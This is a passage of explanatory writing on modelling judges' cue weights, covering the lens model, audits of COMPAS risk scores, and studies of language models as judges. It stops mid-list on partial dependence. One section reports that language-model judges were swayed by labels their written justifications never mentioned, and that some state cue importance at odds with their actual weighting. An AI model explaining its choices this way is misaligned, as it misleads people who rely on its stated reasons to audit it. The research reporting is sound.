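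The result supports using linear models of clinicians for prediction, but it provides little evidence about how clinicians think. A model can outperform the clinician it imitates only by making different judgments, and the typical clinician's ratings correlated only 0.77 with those of the model, an R-squared of about 0.59. Accurate predictions don't validate the model's particular weights either. In an example from *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, an equally weighted sum of test scores, grades and college selectivity correlated 0.48 with later faculty ratings of students, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's judgment. Goldberg thought that researchers who used linear models to explain how clinicians combine cues had done so "probably somewhat inappropriately".

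### Why a weighted sum fits judges who don't add

A linear model can fit well when each cue pushes the judgment in one direction, whatever the values of the other cues. Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, attributes this argument to Dawes and Corrigan (1974). To see how well this argument holds for a few toy rules, suppose that cues are present half the time, scores are spread evenly over a range, and all of them are independent.

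| The judge's rule | R-squared of the best linear student |
|---|---|
| Say yes if both of two cues are present | 0.67 |
| Say yes if at least two of three cues are present | 0.75 |
| Give the larger of two scores | 0.75 |
| Say yes if exactly one of two cues is present | 0 |

None of these judges adds up cues with fixed weights, but a weighted sum captures most of the variation in the top three. With a suitable threshold, it also reproduces every answer of the two yes-or-no rules among them. It fails on the last rule, the earlier example of a linear student with zero weights, because neither cue shifts the answer in a consistent direction. The third rule is harder to detect when scores rise and fall together, as many MMPI scores do, because the larger of two similar scores is close to their average.

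Clinicians seem to have used something like that third rule. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995), Ganzach's reanalysis of Meehl's data, found that models with a term for scatter fitted the ratings better than the linear model did. Scatter measures how far a group of scores spreads around its own mean:

$$S=\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{q}(x_k-\bar x)^2}$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_q$ are the patient's scores on, say, the scales associated with psychosis. Two scores of 70 have a scatter of 0, while scores of 90 and 50 have the same mean and a scatter of about 28. The clinicians tended to see the second patient as more psychotic. In effect, they gave extra weight to the highest score.

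That was sensible, because one strong psychotic symptom was enough for a diagnosis of psychosis. Ganzach later added scatter to the best linear formula for predicting the diagnoses themselves. Its correlation with the diagnosis rose from 0.44 to 0.46 on one set of patients and from 0.41 to 0.45 on another. With gains this small, it is easy to see how researchers had missed the pattern. A high R-squared therefore doesn't rule out an interaction, even one that experts use systematically. (The scatter model is paramorphic too. It fits better, but other rules that favour the highest score might fit equally well.)

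### The lens model equation

The psychologist Egon Brunswik pictured judgment as a lens. The true state of the world, such as a patient's diagnosis, is on one side, and the judgment is on the other. The cues lie between them, and each is related to both to some degree. To apply the lens model, an analyst fits two linear models to the same cues, one to predict the truth and one to predict the judgment.

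Each variable then splits into a predicted part and a residual. The residuals are uncorrelated with every weighted sum of the cues, so the truth and the judgment can correlate only through their predicted parts or through their residuals. This gives the lens model equation, which Goldberg took from Tucker:

$$r_a=R_e\,R_s\,G+C\sqrt{(1-R_e^2)(1-R_s^2)}$$

- $r_a$, achievement, is the correlation between the judgments and the truth.
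- $R_e$ is the correlation between the truth and its linear prediction from the cues. It measures how informative the cues are when weighted as well as possible.
- $R_s$ is the correlation between the judgments and their linear prediction. Its square is the fidelity of the linear student, measured as R-squared.
- $G$, matching, is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. It is 1 if the judge's weights order cases just as the best weights do, and negative if they tend to order them backwards.
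- $C$ is the correlation between the two sets of residuals. A positive value means that the judgments contain valid information that neither linear model captures, perhaps from a nonlinear rule or a cue that the analyst left out.

Goldberg's averages for the 29 clinicians were $G=0.68$, $R_e=0.46$, $R_s=0.77$ and $C=0.08$. The linear part is $0.68\times0.46\times0.77\approx0.24$ and the residual part is $0.08\times0.89\times0.64\approx0.05$, for a total of about 0.29. The observed average was 0.28. (The equation holds exactly for each clinician, but not for averages across clinicians.)

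Replacing the clinician with the linear student sets $R_s$ to 1 and removes the residual term, leaving $r_a=GR_e=0.31$. Perfect consistency raises $r_a$ by about 0.07, but losing the valid part of the residual, which probably included some of Ganzach's scatter rule, lowers it by about 0.05.

The comparison can also reveal bias. In *The weighing of pathological and non-pathological information in clinical judgment*, Ganzach (2000) compared linear models of the same clinicians with linear models of their patients' diagnoses and found that the clinicians gave signs of pathology too much weight.

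### Language models as judges of hotel reviews

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, November 2026) applied the lens model to language models. One of its tasks used the 1,600 hotel reviews from the fake-review studies. Laubrock tested six base models, which had learned only to continue text, and the assistants that their developers had made from them through further training, known as post-training. The prompt explained what genuine and fake reviews were and asked which kind the given review was. Laubrock then compared the probabilities that the model gave to the answers "Truthful" and "Deceptive".

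The models were bad at ranking genuine reviews above fake ones. The table gives their AUC on this task, converted from the sensitivity measure that Laubrock reports. The last column is for a probe, a linear classifier that he trained to tell the two kinds of review apart using the post-trained model's internal activations.

| Model | Answers before post-training | Answers after post-training | Probe after post-training |
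|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.97 |

Laubrock's lens analysis covered four of the models and measured 15 cues in each review, including length, spatial details, and the rates of emotion words and first-person pronouns. Together the cues predicted moderately well whether a review was genuine ($R_e=0.56$). First-person pronouns were the most valid cue, correlating −0.33 with being genuine, which is consistent with the association of "my" and "husband" with fake reviews in Ott and colleagues' data. Review length correlated only 0.03 with being genuine. Yet after post-training, all the models treated long, detailed reviews as truthful and ignored first-person pronouns.

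Post-training made the cue weights worse in Gemma 3 4B, where matching fell from 0.83 to 0.26, but better in Qwen3, where it rose from 0.17 to 0.53. If the answers had been a perfectly linear function of the cues, achievement would have been $GR_e$, which fell from 0.46 to 0.15 for Gemma and rose from 0.10 to 0.30 for Qwen3.

The base Gemma model fell well short of that ceiling. Its AUC was 0.62, whereas a correlation of 0.46 would give an AUC of about 0.77 for normally distributed scores. A high $G$ shows that the part of the answers that follows the cues is related to the truth in the right direction, but that part can be small. The base models mostly judged by whether the review was positive, which accounted for 41% to 90% of the variation in their answers, even though half of the positive reviews were fake.

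Matching can also be negative. In another task, Laubrock asked models whether people or AI had written short German chat messages. For the post-trained versions of both Gemma models and Qwen3, $G$ was between −0.49 and −0.61. Several of the post-trained models treated long words and adjectives as signs of AI, but in this collection both were slightly more typical of the students' messages. A judge that applied such weights more consistently would be less accurate.

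Random error lowers a clinician's $R_s$. It has almost no effect on $R_s$ for these models, because Laubrock read their scores directly from their probabilities, which are essentially the same each time for a given prompt. Whatever the linear student misses must therefore come from nonlinearity or from cues outside the list.

Laubrock cautions that many of the text properties are correlated, so the results show which ones the answers are associated with rather than which ones cause them. To test whether the models rely on pronouns, someone would have to change only the pronouns in a review.

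### Information that the answers don't use

Unlike the models, the probes were trained on the correct labels, which gave them an advantage. Their success shows that the information needed to spot fakes is present inside the model and easy to extract. This isn't very surprising, because a classifier that only counted words had an AUC of 0.96 on the same reviews. As Laubrock points out, though, a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information.

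Laubrock tried to test whether the models' answers depend on their internal information about whether a review is genuine or fake. He shifted the model's internal state, at the point where it produces the answer, along the direction that separates the two kinds of review. In four tests on two models, this changed the answer no more than shifts in arbitrary directions did. That is consistent with the answers not depending on this information, but it is weak evidence because, as he notes, the test can miss a direction that contributes to the answer.

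*What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) found a similar gap between language models' ability to identify a cue when asked directly and the cue's effect on their judgment. Across 500 test scenarios, models that could identify a cue were not necessarily influenced by it to the same degree.

### Comparing the weights of different judges

Developers often use language models to decide which of two responses to a question is better. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 21 of these judges on about 50,000 pairs of responses. They asked each judge which response was better overall and, separately, which had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity or correctness. They then fitted logistic regressions to predict each judge's overall choices from its own attribute ratings. These regressions predicted about 82% of the choices.

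The weights were nearly the same when Cao and colleagues fitted them to different halves of the data (reliability 0.91 to 0.99), but they varied between judges, with an average correlation of 0.61. For example, the weight for empathy was larger than the weight for correctness in one version of Google's Gemma. Cao and colleagues say that the weights describe a judge's behaviour and not its internal computation, which was also Hoffman's position. The high reliability doesn't show that the judges rely on the attributes with large weights. If clearer responses also tend to be more correct, this will be true in both halves of the data, and the regression will divide the weight between clarity and correctness in the same way each time, even if that division is wrong.

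In May 2026, Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, used linear weights to compare language models with organisations. They fitted one logistic regression to an organisation's past decisions and another to a model's decisions on the same cases, with the same cues and a squared penalty. They then computed the cosine similarity of the two lists of coefficients:

$$\cos\theta=\frac{\beta_{\text{org}}\cdot\beta_{\text{model}}}{\lVert\beta_{\text{org}}\rVert\,\lVert\beta_{\text{model}}\rVert}$$

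which is 1 if the coefficients are proportional and −1 if they are exactly opposed.

The similarity between ten language models' weights and the court's ranged from −0.21 to 0.84 on 1,000 European Court of Human Rights cases about the right to a fair trial, each described by 45 yes-or-no cues. Models with weights closer to the court's also agreed with its decisions more often (a correlation of 0.85, counting each model under three kinds of prompt). On German consumer loans, similarity was close to zero or negative for all five models tested, and their accuracy was near chance. A linear model predicted the language models' loan decisions with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 for the bank's own decisions, so the low similarity scores don't mean that the regressions failed to describe the models.

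This measure can be misleading when cues are correlated. If two cues always occur together, an organisation that relies only on one and a model that relies equally strongly on the other get the same evenly split weights, and a cosine similarity of 1. Weller and Barkett's claim that the fitted weights capture the model's actual cue-weighting function is therefore too strong, though they acknowledge that high similarity is only a proxy for similar decision processes.

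Their loan study includes a modern version of Hoffman's 100 points. The researchers told the models how much weight the bank had given to each cue. The models moved towards the bank's weights for the applicant's checking account and the length of the loan, but not for sex and marital status or foreign-worker status. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the relative weight on foreign-worker status fell from 0.15 to 0.03, yet the model labelled that attribute highly important in 56.8% of cases.

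The conflict between the stated and fitted weights is worth investigating, but the fitted weight isn't necessarily right. Weller and Barkett divide each cue by its standard deviation, so a cue that nearly every applicant shares gets a small coefficient even if the model reacts strongly to it. Changing only that cue in a set of applications would show how strongly the model reacts.

### Three surface cues that predict a model's choices

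A few surface cues can predict a language model's choices better than the model's own statements do. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models questions such as which of two rivers is longer. They also asked for each river's length in separate prompts. The models often didn't choose the river that was longer by their own figures, even though doing so would have given more correct answers.

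They then fitted logistic regressions to the models' choices using three surface cues: which item came first in the question, which was more popular online, and which was more closely associated with words like "longest". For the smallest models, with one or two billion parameters, these cues predicted the choices better than the models' own numbers did. For larger models, the numbers were the better predictor, although the surface cues remained competitive.

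It is easy to predict choices better than the stated numbers do when the choices are nearly random. On questions about building heights, the regressions correctly predicted between 57% and 73% of choices across the ten models, while guessing would get about half right. The students identified real tendencies but left much of the models' behavior unexplained.

The evidence that models rely on a cue is strongest for order, because Lehmann and colleagues asked every question with the two items in both orders. On a balanced set of questions, the 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 was almost twice as likely to be right when the correct answer was in its preferred position. The researchers couldn't vary a river's popularity alone, so they had to compare different pairs of items to test the effect of popularity. They balanced the other measured cues, but an unmeasured property correlated with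 popularity could still explain part of its effect.

*The Silent Judge* (2025) attached labels to the two responses that a language model was comparing, then swapped the labels. The models favoured responses labelled as dating from 2025 over those labelled 1950, and responses labelled as human-written over those labelled as AI-written. Because only the labels changed, the shift in verdicts shows that the models relied on them, though their written justifications never mentioned the labels.

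## COMPAS: one risk score and four accounts of what it depends on

A lens model is useful only if the analyst has the cues that the judge used, and outsiders don't have them for some of the risk scores used in American courts. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) scores the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Its developer, Northpointe (equivant since 2017), treats the formula as a trade secret. Officials in Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS mainly to decide who should stay in jail before trial. Four teams tried to work out from the county's scores what COMPAS depends on, and they reached different conclusions about race and age.

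COMPAS rates each defendant from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 counts as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. A general score covers any new offence, and a separate violent score covers only violent ones. The teams had past scores, criminal records and basic details such as age. They lacked many of the questionnaire answers used to calculate the scores, and they couldn't run COMPAS on invented defendants.

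*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) points out that race is not an explicit input to COMPAS. Changing only a defendant's recorded race would therefore leave the score unchanged, so COMPAS does not rely on race in the strict sense. The dispute is about whether Black defendants get higher scores than white defendants with the same age and criminal record, and if so, which inputs cause the difference.

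### ProPublica's race coefficient

The news organisation ProPublica got two years of scores through a public records request and matched them with court and jail records. Its 2016 method page, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, describes a logistic regression fitted to the general scores of 6,172 defendants. This student predicts whether COMPAS rated a person medium or high, as opposed to low. A second regression does the same for 4,020 violent scores. The main coefficients were:

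| Cue | General score | Violent score |
|---|---|---|
| Black (compared with white) | 0.477 | 0.659 |
| Under 25 (compared with 25 to 45) | 1.308 | 3.146 |
| Over 45 (compared with 25 to 45) | −1.356 | −1.742 |
| Female | 0.221 | −0.729 |
| Each prior offence | 0.269 | 0.138 |
| Misdemeanour charge (compared with felony) | −0.311 | −0.164 |
| Reoffended within two years | 0.686 | 0.934 |
| Constant | −1.526 | −2.243 |

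The coefficients add up to the logarithm of the odds of a higher score, so the coefficient of 0.477 for Black defendants multiplies those odds by about 1.61. ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. That figure is correct for the regression's reference case, which is a man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no new offence in the next two years. His predicted chance of a higher score is 17.9% if he is white and 25.9% if he is Black. If the same man has five prior offences, the chances are 45.5% and 57.3%, so he is only 26% more likely to get a higher score if he is Black.

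ProPublica included later offences in its analysis to allow for real differences in reoffending between the groups, although these offences had not yet happened when COMPAS calculated the scores.

In equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe objected that the regressions were misspecified and that the conclusion of racial bias was false. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answers that the regression was meant to test whether race was associated with high scores after controlling for age, sex and criminal history, and that these factors could not explain the gap. But if Black and white defendants gave different answers to questions about work or drugs, and COMPAS used those answers, the race coefficient would absorb the difference. It would also absorb age differences that three broad age groups miss.

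ProPublica also had evidence that didn't depend on a student model. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk.

### An additive student beside a model of real outcomes

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Distill-and-Compare*, fitted a more flexible student and gave it something to be compared with. (Distillation is another name for training a student on a teacher's outputs.) Their method works as follows:

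1. Fit an additive student to the risk scores by minimising squared error.
2. Fit a second additive model to what actually happened, such as whether each person reoffended, using the same people and the same features.
3. For each feature, subtract the second model's curve from the student's.

This is essentially the lens model with curves in place of weights. Both models have the form

$$g=h_0+\sum_i h_i(x_i)+\sum_{i\ne j}h_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

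where each $h_i$ is a curve for one feature, built from many short decision trees, and each optional $h_{ij}$ represents an interaction between two features. Because both models are sums, an analyst can subtract them term by term, which wouldn't work with two decision trees. If the difference $h_i^{\text{score}}(x_i)-h_i^{\text{outcome}}(x_i)$ is positive, the score attaches more risk to that value of the feature than the outcomes do. Tan and colleagues computed confidence intervals for the differences so that they wouldn't mistake noise for a disagreement.

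The two models must also be on a common scale. With Chicago's police score, for example, the outcome hardly varied with the score below 350 on a 500-point scale, but varied steeply with it above that. Tan and colleagues reshaped that score before fitting the student. They did not reshape the COMPAS scores, because those already rose in line with the log-odds of reoffending.

The interaction terms can also be informative. On data from the online lender Lending Club, the outcome model showed that having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans issued in 2007 and 2008, around the subprime crisis, than for later ones. The student model trained on the company's risk ratings showed a much weaker effect. Tan and colleagues suggest that the company may have been slow to update its model.

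#### Checks on models that were partly known

They first tried the method on two scores about which they had independent information. One was a published formula for the chance that a person stopped by New York police has a weapon:

$$S=3\cdot\text{suspicious object}+1\cdot\text{sight or sound of crime}+1\cdot\text{bulge in clothing}$$

Each term is 1 if the officer recorded that circumstance and 0 otherwise. The researchers applied the formula to 126,457 stops from 2012, each with 40 recorded features. The student model recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1, and gave the other features a weight of zero.

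The other was the Chicago score, which estimated a person's risk of being involved in a shooting as a victim or an offender. The police had released 16 features and said that the score used only eight. Tan and colleagues gave the student all 16, and the student's curves for the eight unused features, including race and sex, were flat. The outcome model's curves for those features were not flat, so the features carried information about shootings that the score did not use.

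The New York check was easy because the teacher was a weighted sum. The Chicago check is more impressive because the researchers had not been told the model's form. But both datasets contained the inputs that mattered, so neither check shows how an additive student behaves when most of those inputs are missing.

A flat race curve also doesn't show that a model treats racial groups alike. The student is trained on race together with every other feature, so the curve shows only what race adds once the others are known. A score built on neighbourhood and arrests could treat two groups very differently and still produce a flat curve. Tan and colleagues suggest that a flat curve can also show whether a model is biased without using race, which seems too strong a claim. Even a student that closely matches an unfair model can look fairer than the model is.

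#### The COMPAS curves

For COMPAS, the student and the outcome model agreed closely on the effect of prior offences but differed on race and sex. The student assigned more risk to African Americans and women than the outcome model did, and less to white defendants and men. Tan and colleagues caution that the outcomes may themselves reflect discrimination.

The age curves were similar between 20 and 70 but differed outside that range. At 18 and 19, the student's curve showed low risk, while the outcome model's curve appeared to show the highest risk for the youngest defendants. Only 3% of the sample was aged 18 to 20. Tan and colleagues list several possible reasons for the difference, including interactions that COMPAS may not model and inputs they didn't have.

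"Distill-and-Compare" includes a test for missing inputs. If the scores depend on an unrecorded feature that also predicts reoffending, the student and the outcome model will tend to be wrong about the same people, and their errors should be positively correlated. (The quantity $C$ in the lens model equation uses a similar idea.) For COMPAS the correlation was between 0.10 and 0.13, while for the other three scores it was indistinguishable from zero or very close to it. The COMPAS correlation is small but points to missing inputs. The test can't detect an input that affects the scores without predicting reoffending, which is the kind an auditor might most want to find.

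The student's limited fidelity also suggests that something was missing. Its typical error (the root mean squared error) was 2.01 points on the ten-point scale, compared with 2.11 for a linear model and 2.02 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can represent complicated interactions. If the scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10, always guessing the average would give an error of 2.87, so the additive student's R-squared would be only about 0.51. Training on about 3,000 more people reduced the error only to 1.98. More data of the same kind and more complicated students were therefore unlikely to help much.

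Tan and colleagues' student model used a flexible curve for age instead of ProPublica's three broad age groups, and it still associated being Black with higher scores. Coarse age groups therefore can't fully explain ProPublica's race coefficient, although missing inputs could affect both analyses.

### Reliance across all the good students

Because several students can fit about equally well, Fisher and colleagues measure reliance in every good student and report the range.

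Their measure for a single model is based on shuffling. Take the students' predictions of COMPAS scores, give each person somebody else's value for the variable of interest, and see how much the error grows. For two randomly chosen people $a$ and $b$, model reliance is

$$\mathrm{MR}(f)=\frac{\mathbb E\,L\big(f(x_1^{(a)},x_2^{(b)}),\,y^{(b)}\big)}{\mathbb E\,L\big(f(x_1^{(b)},x_2^{(b)}),\,y^{(b)}\big)}$$

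where $x_1$ is the variable or group of variables being tested, $x_2$ is everything else, $y$ is the score to be predicted and $L$ is the squared error. A value of 1 means that shuffling makes no difference, and 2 means that it doubles the error. Suppose $y=x_1+\text{noise}$, where $x_1$ and the noise are independent and each have variance 1, and the model is $f=x_1$. The ordinary error is 1. After shuffling, the error comes from the noise and from two unrelated values of $x_1$, so it is 3, and $\mathrm{MR}=3$.

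This differs from dropping a variable and retraining. Retraining produces a second model, which may compensate by using other variables, so comparing the two doesn't measure how much either model relies on the dropped variable.

Fisher and colleagues then choose a class of models $F$, a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The good models, which they call the Rashomon set after Kurosawa's film about conflicting witnesses, are

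$$R=\{f\in F:\ \mathrm{error}(f)\le\mathrm{error}(f_{\text{ref}})+\varepsilon\}$$

and model class reliance is the range from the smallest to the largest reliance among them:

$$\Big[\min_{f\in R}\mathrm{MR}(f),\ \max_{f\in R}\mathrm{MR}(f)\Big]$$

In the earlier example, two cues always occur together and have a total weight of 4. If the weights can't be negative and the leftover error has variance 1, the range for either cue runs from 1 to 9. With a range this wide, the analyst can't determine from the data which cue matters.

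Dong and Rudin (2020), in *Variable Importance Clouds*, extend the idea by recording how much each good model relies on every variable. A plot of these values can show, for instance, that one variable is important only in models where another is not, a pattern that separate ranges for each variable would hide.

#### The ranges for COMPAS

Fisher and colleagues applied the method to the violent recidivism scores of 3,373 Black and white defendants. They used a flexible class of smooth, curved models with five variables. They set up the class and the reference model on 500 of the defendants and computed reliance on the other 2,873. A model counted as good if its error was at most about 10% higher than the reference model's.

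| Variables shuffled together | Reference model | Range over good models | 95% confidence interval for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, prior offences and whether the charge is a felony | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

They conclude that race and sex play at most a modest role, smaller than that of age, priors and type of charge. The ranges for the two sets of variables don't overlap, though their confidence intervals do slightly.

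Even if reliance is "modest", the upper end of the range, 1.56, would allow for an effect that many people would consider important. In a well-fitted additive model with independent variables, reliance equals $1+2V/E$, where $V$ is the variance that the tested variables contribute to the prediction and $E$ is the model's squared error. As a rough guide, a reliance of 1.56 corresponds to a contribution whose standard deviation is about half the model's typical error. If that error were 2 points, as it was for Tan and colleagues' student models of the general score, the contribution would be about one point out of ten. The reliance figure covers race and sex together, so it doesn't isolate race.

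Fisher and colleagues' conclusion about COMPAS itself requires the further assumption that at least one good model in their class relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on unmeasured proxies for them. No one can check this without the missing inputs. The reliance ratio is also undefined for COMPAS itself, because COMPAS predicts its own scores perfectly and the denominator would be zero. It is safer to read the ranges as describing how well these five variables can predict COMPAS scores, and how much that prediction has to use race and sex.

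Shuffling can also create unrealistic people, such as an 18-year-old with 30 prior offences, and a model's errors on them may be a poor guide to its behaviour on real defendants. Fisher and colleagues define a conditional version that exchanges values only between people who match on the other variables. It measures how much the model relies on information that only the tested variable provides. Exact matches become scarce when there are many variables, so the conditional version usually needs further assumptions.

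### The lowest score at each age

The fourth team, which also included Cynthia Rudin, tried to isolate one part of the COMPAS formula without fitting a student model to everyone in the data. In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) started from Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which describes the violent score as a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest and three subscales. The subscales summarise questionnaire items on violence, past noncompliance, and education and work. Only the two age variables have negative weights. COMPAS converts this raw score to a scale from 1 to 10 by comparison with a local population.

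Imagine plotting everyone's raw score against age. Most people have some criminal history or other risk factor that pushes their score up. But if at each age there is somebody with nothing to push it up, the lowest score at that age shows the contribution of age alone. The argument rests on four assumptions:

- At most ages, the data include someone whose first arrest was at their current age and who has the lowest possible value on every subscale.
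- The raw score is a sum of separate functions of age, age at first arrest and each subscale.
- The subscales never lower the score.
- At any given age, the lowest score belongs to people whose first arrest was at that age and whose subscales contribute nothing.

If the guide's formula were literally correct, the lowest scores would fall along a straight line. Instead they bend. Rudin and colleagues removed fewer than ten apparent errors for each score, then fitted connected line segments to the lowest scores among people with no known record. For the general score at age $a$, they obtained

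$$f_{\text{age}}(a)=\begin{cases}-0.056a-0.181,&a\le 33.27\\-0.033a-0.961,&33.27<a<49.82\\-0.021a-1.534,&a\ge 49.82\end{cases}$$

and for the violent score

$$f_{\text{viol}}(a)=\begin{cases}-0.205a+1.815,&a\le 21.77\\-0.070a-1.114,&21.77<a\le 34.51\\-0.040a-2.151,&34.51<a<47.91\\-0.026a-2.865,&a\ge 47.91\end{cases}$$

The violent score thus falls about eight times as fast per year at 20 as at 50. The table compares these curves with ProPublica's age groups.

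| Age | ProPublica's group | Age part of general score | Age part of violent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Under 25 | −1.19 | −1.88 |
| 24 | Under 25 | −1.53 | −2.79 |
| 27 | 25 to 45 | −1.69 | −3.00 |
| 33 | 25 to 45 | −2.03 | −3.42 |
| 45 | 25 to 45 | −2.45 | −3.95 |
| 60 | Over 45 | −2.79 | −4.43 |

The preprint by Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, reports that the median age at assessment was 27 for African Americans and 33 for white defendants. ProPublica's regression treats those two ages as identical, but on the reconstructed curves the younger person's general score is 0.34 higher. A regression that can't see this difference in age may attribute part of it to race. (The preprint wrongly said that ProPublica had assumed a straight-line effect of age. The published article describes the three groups correctly.)

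#### How secure is the curve?

The fit used only 100 people for the general score and 92 for the violent one, but it has more support than those numbers suggest. At many ages, several people shared exactly the same lowest score, as expected if age alone determined those people's scores. Young defendants outnumber older ones, and larger groups are more likely to contain extreme scores, which could have distorted the curve. However, the curve hardly changed when the researchers sampled at most 150 people of each age.

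The weak point of the reconstruction is its assumption about the unobserved subscales. If hardly any 18-year-olds could get the best possible value on the education and work items, those items would contribute to even the lowest scores at 18, and the reconstructed curve would be too steep at young ages. The repeated identical scores make this less likely but don't rule it out.

The curve also conflicts with the one from Tan and colleagues' student, which shows low risk at 18 and 19, where Rudin and colleagues' curves are highest. Rudin and colleagues think an additive model was probably the right choice, but no student fitted to ProPublica's limited features can be trusted, because it will use age as a proxy for missing inputs correlated with it. This could explain the conflict. COMPAS counts past sentences to probation, jail and prison, and an 18-year-old has had little time to receive any.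 A student given only the number of prior offences might then attribute the resulting low scores to youth itself.

#### Does race matter once age is corrected?

A direct test would be to put the new age curve into ProPublica's regression and see how much of the race coefficient remains. Rudin and colleagues say that such a correction could reduce the problem but would miss their larger point about secrecy. For their main evidence, they subtracted the age curve from each raw score and predicted the remainder with and without race as a feature. For the general score, adding race reduced the typical error from 0.573 to 0.562 for a linear model and from 0.521 to 0.506 for boosted decision trees. They conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

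These improvements are small, but a fairly large group difference may improve predictions only slightly. If two groups of equal size didn't differ on the other features, a gap of about 0.22 points between them would produce a fall in error from 0.573 to 0.562. That gap is equivalent to being four years younger on the steepest part of the general age curve. The result therefore supports a smaller racial gap than ProPublica's regression might suggest, but not the absence of one.

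Rudin and colleagues call ProPublica's conclusions invalid. That is fair if the conclusion is that COMPAS uses race or some proxy for it beyond age and criminal history, because the regression can't establish this. But the association between race and score remained when Rudin and colleagues repeated the regression on their own version of the data. They found a race coefficient of 0.521, slightly larger than ProPublica's. It is still uncertain how much of the association comes from the age groups, how much comes from the missing questionnaire answers, and whether COMPAS ought to use those answers. One of them is about how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage.

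### The developer's reply and the missing inputs

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, representing Northpointe, published a response, which *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes. They said that the guide's formula was an informal description for practitioners and that transformations of the variables were beyond its scope. Rudin and colleagues remark that this supposedly informal description is an equation, and they take the reply about transformations as a sign that COMPAS transforms age nonlinearly, as they had inferred.

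The sides also disagreed about the number of inputs. Rudin and colleagues had described COMPAS as based on up to 137 variables. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, written about a different study, says that most of the 137 describe a person's needs and are not used to predict risk. Rudin and colleagues accept in their rejoinder that the violent score uses at most 26 of them.

The objection about missing inputs still holds after this correction, because a student that lacks 22 relevant inputs can misattribute effects just as badly as one that lacks 130. According to their list of subscale items, the general score draws on 26 items besides the age variables. They could calculate only four of those, and 11 of the 26 for the violent score. All the items on education, work and drug use were missing.

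Rudin and colleagues had argued that their curve captured all of the effect of age, because adding age back as a feature barely improved predictions of the remainder. Northpointe pointed out that both sets of features included age at first arrest, so the comparison had never removed age completely. Rudin and colleagues replied that they had looked for an effect of age at first arrest and found none.

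Northpointe's more important objection was that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. They had originally concluded that COMPAS depends only weakly on criminal history, which was surprising for such a score and hard to reconcile with the prior-offence curve in Tan and colleagues' student. When they switched to arrests, they found a clearer relationship between criminal involvement and the lowest scores. They now thought that cleaner data might allow the dependence on criminal history to be recovered. The dependence may therefore have looked weak partly because of how they had measured criminal history.

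### Replacing the score or auditing it

Rudin and colleagues think the main lesson of the dispute is that courts shouldn't use secret models. They argue that simple rules based on age and criminal history predict reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS or complicated machine learning models. One such rule, which they give as an illustration rather than a recommendation, predicts a new arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for anyone aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. A reader can object to that rule immediately, without training a student model to imitate it. Rudin made the same case for high-stakes decisions generally in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*.

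A published formula would also help people correct mistakes. The preprint describes a prisoner who was denied parole after an error in his COMPAS form. He later found the error, but couldn't show that it had changed his score because the calculation was secret. The secrecy also makes it hard for judges to adjust a score for something it leaves out, such as a new drug treatment programme, because they don't know how much the score already allows for age or past arrests.

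An interpretable model can still be controversial. In the preprint, Rudin and colleagues tested a rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under and nobody else. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for African American defendants than for white defendants, because the African American defendants tended to be younger. By ProPublica's comparison of error rates, age alone would be an unfair predictor, though COMPAS showed a larger disparity. Publishing the rule lets everyone see what is in dispute, but it doesn't settle whether courts should use it.

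Auditors may still need student models even if they accept all this. Tan and colleagues designed their method for outsiders who have a set of past scores and outcomes, because companies often don't release their models or allow unrestricted queries. Unlike a county choosing a risk score, a newspaper investigating one already in use can't insist on a published formula. Tan and colleagues also say that an additive student model covers many features at once, so auditors don't have to decide in advance which kind of bias to look for.

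Northpointe says that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its risk variables and scoring process. An agency could therefore rescore a defendant after changing one questionnaire answer, which none of the four teams could do. Rudin and colleagues report that, as of 2020, the company was trying to make the model public under a patent.

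## Average-effect curves that hide opposite effects

Instead of fitting a student, an analyst who can run a model on any input can change one feature and see how the output changes. The four COMPAS teams could not do this. *Greedy function approximation* (Friedman, 2001) introduced the partial dependence plot, which summarises many such changes in a single curve. It is a popular kind of global explanation, but the curve can be flat for a feature that matters in every case, and it can depend on the model's output for inputs that could never occur.

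### Partial dependence

To draw the curve for one feature, such as age in a model of credit risk, an analyst does the following:

1. Choose a value, say 30.
2. Set age to 30 for every case in the dataset and leave the other features alone.
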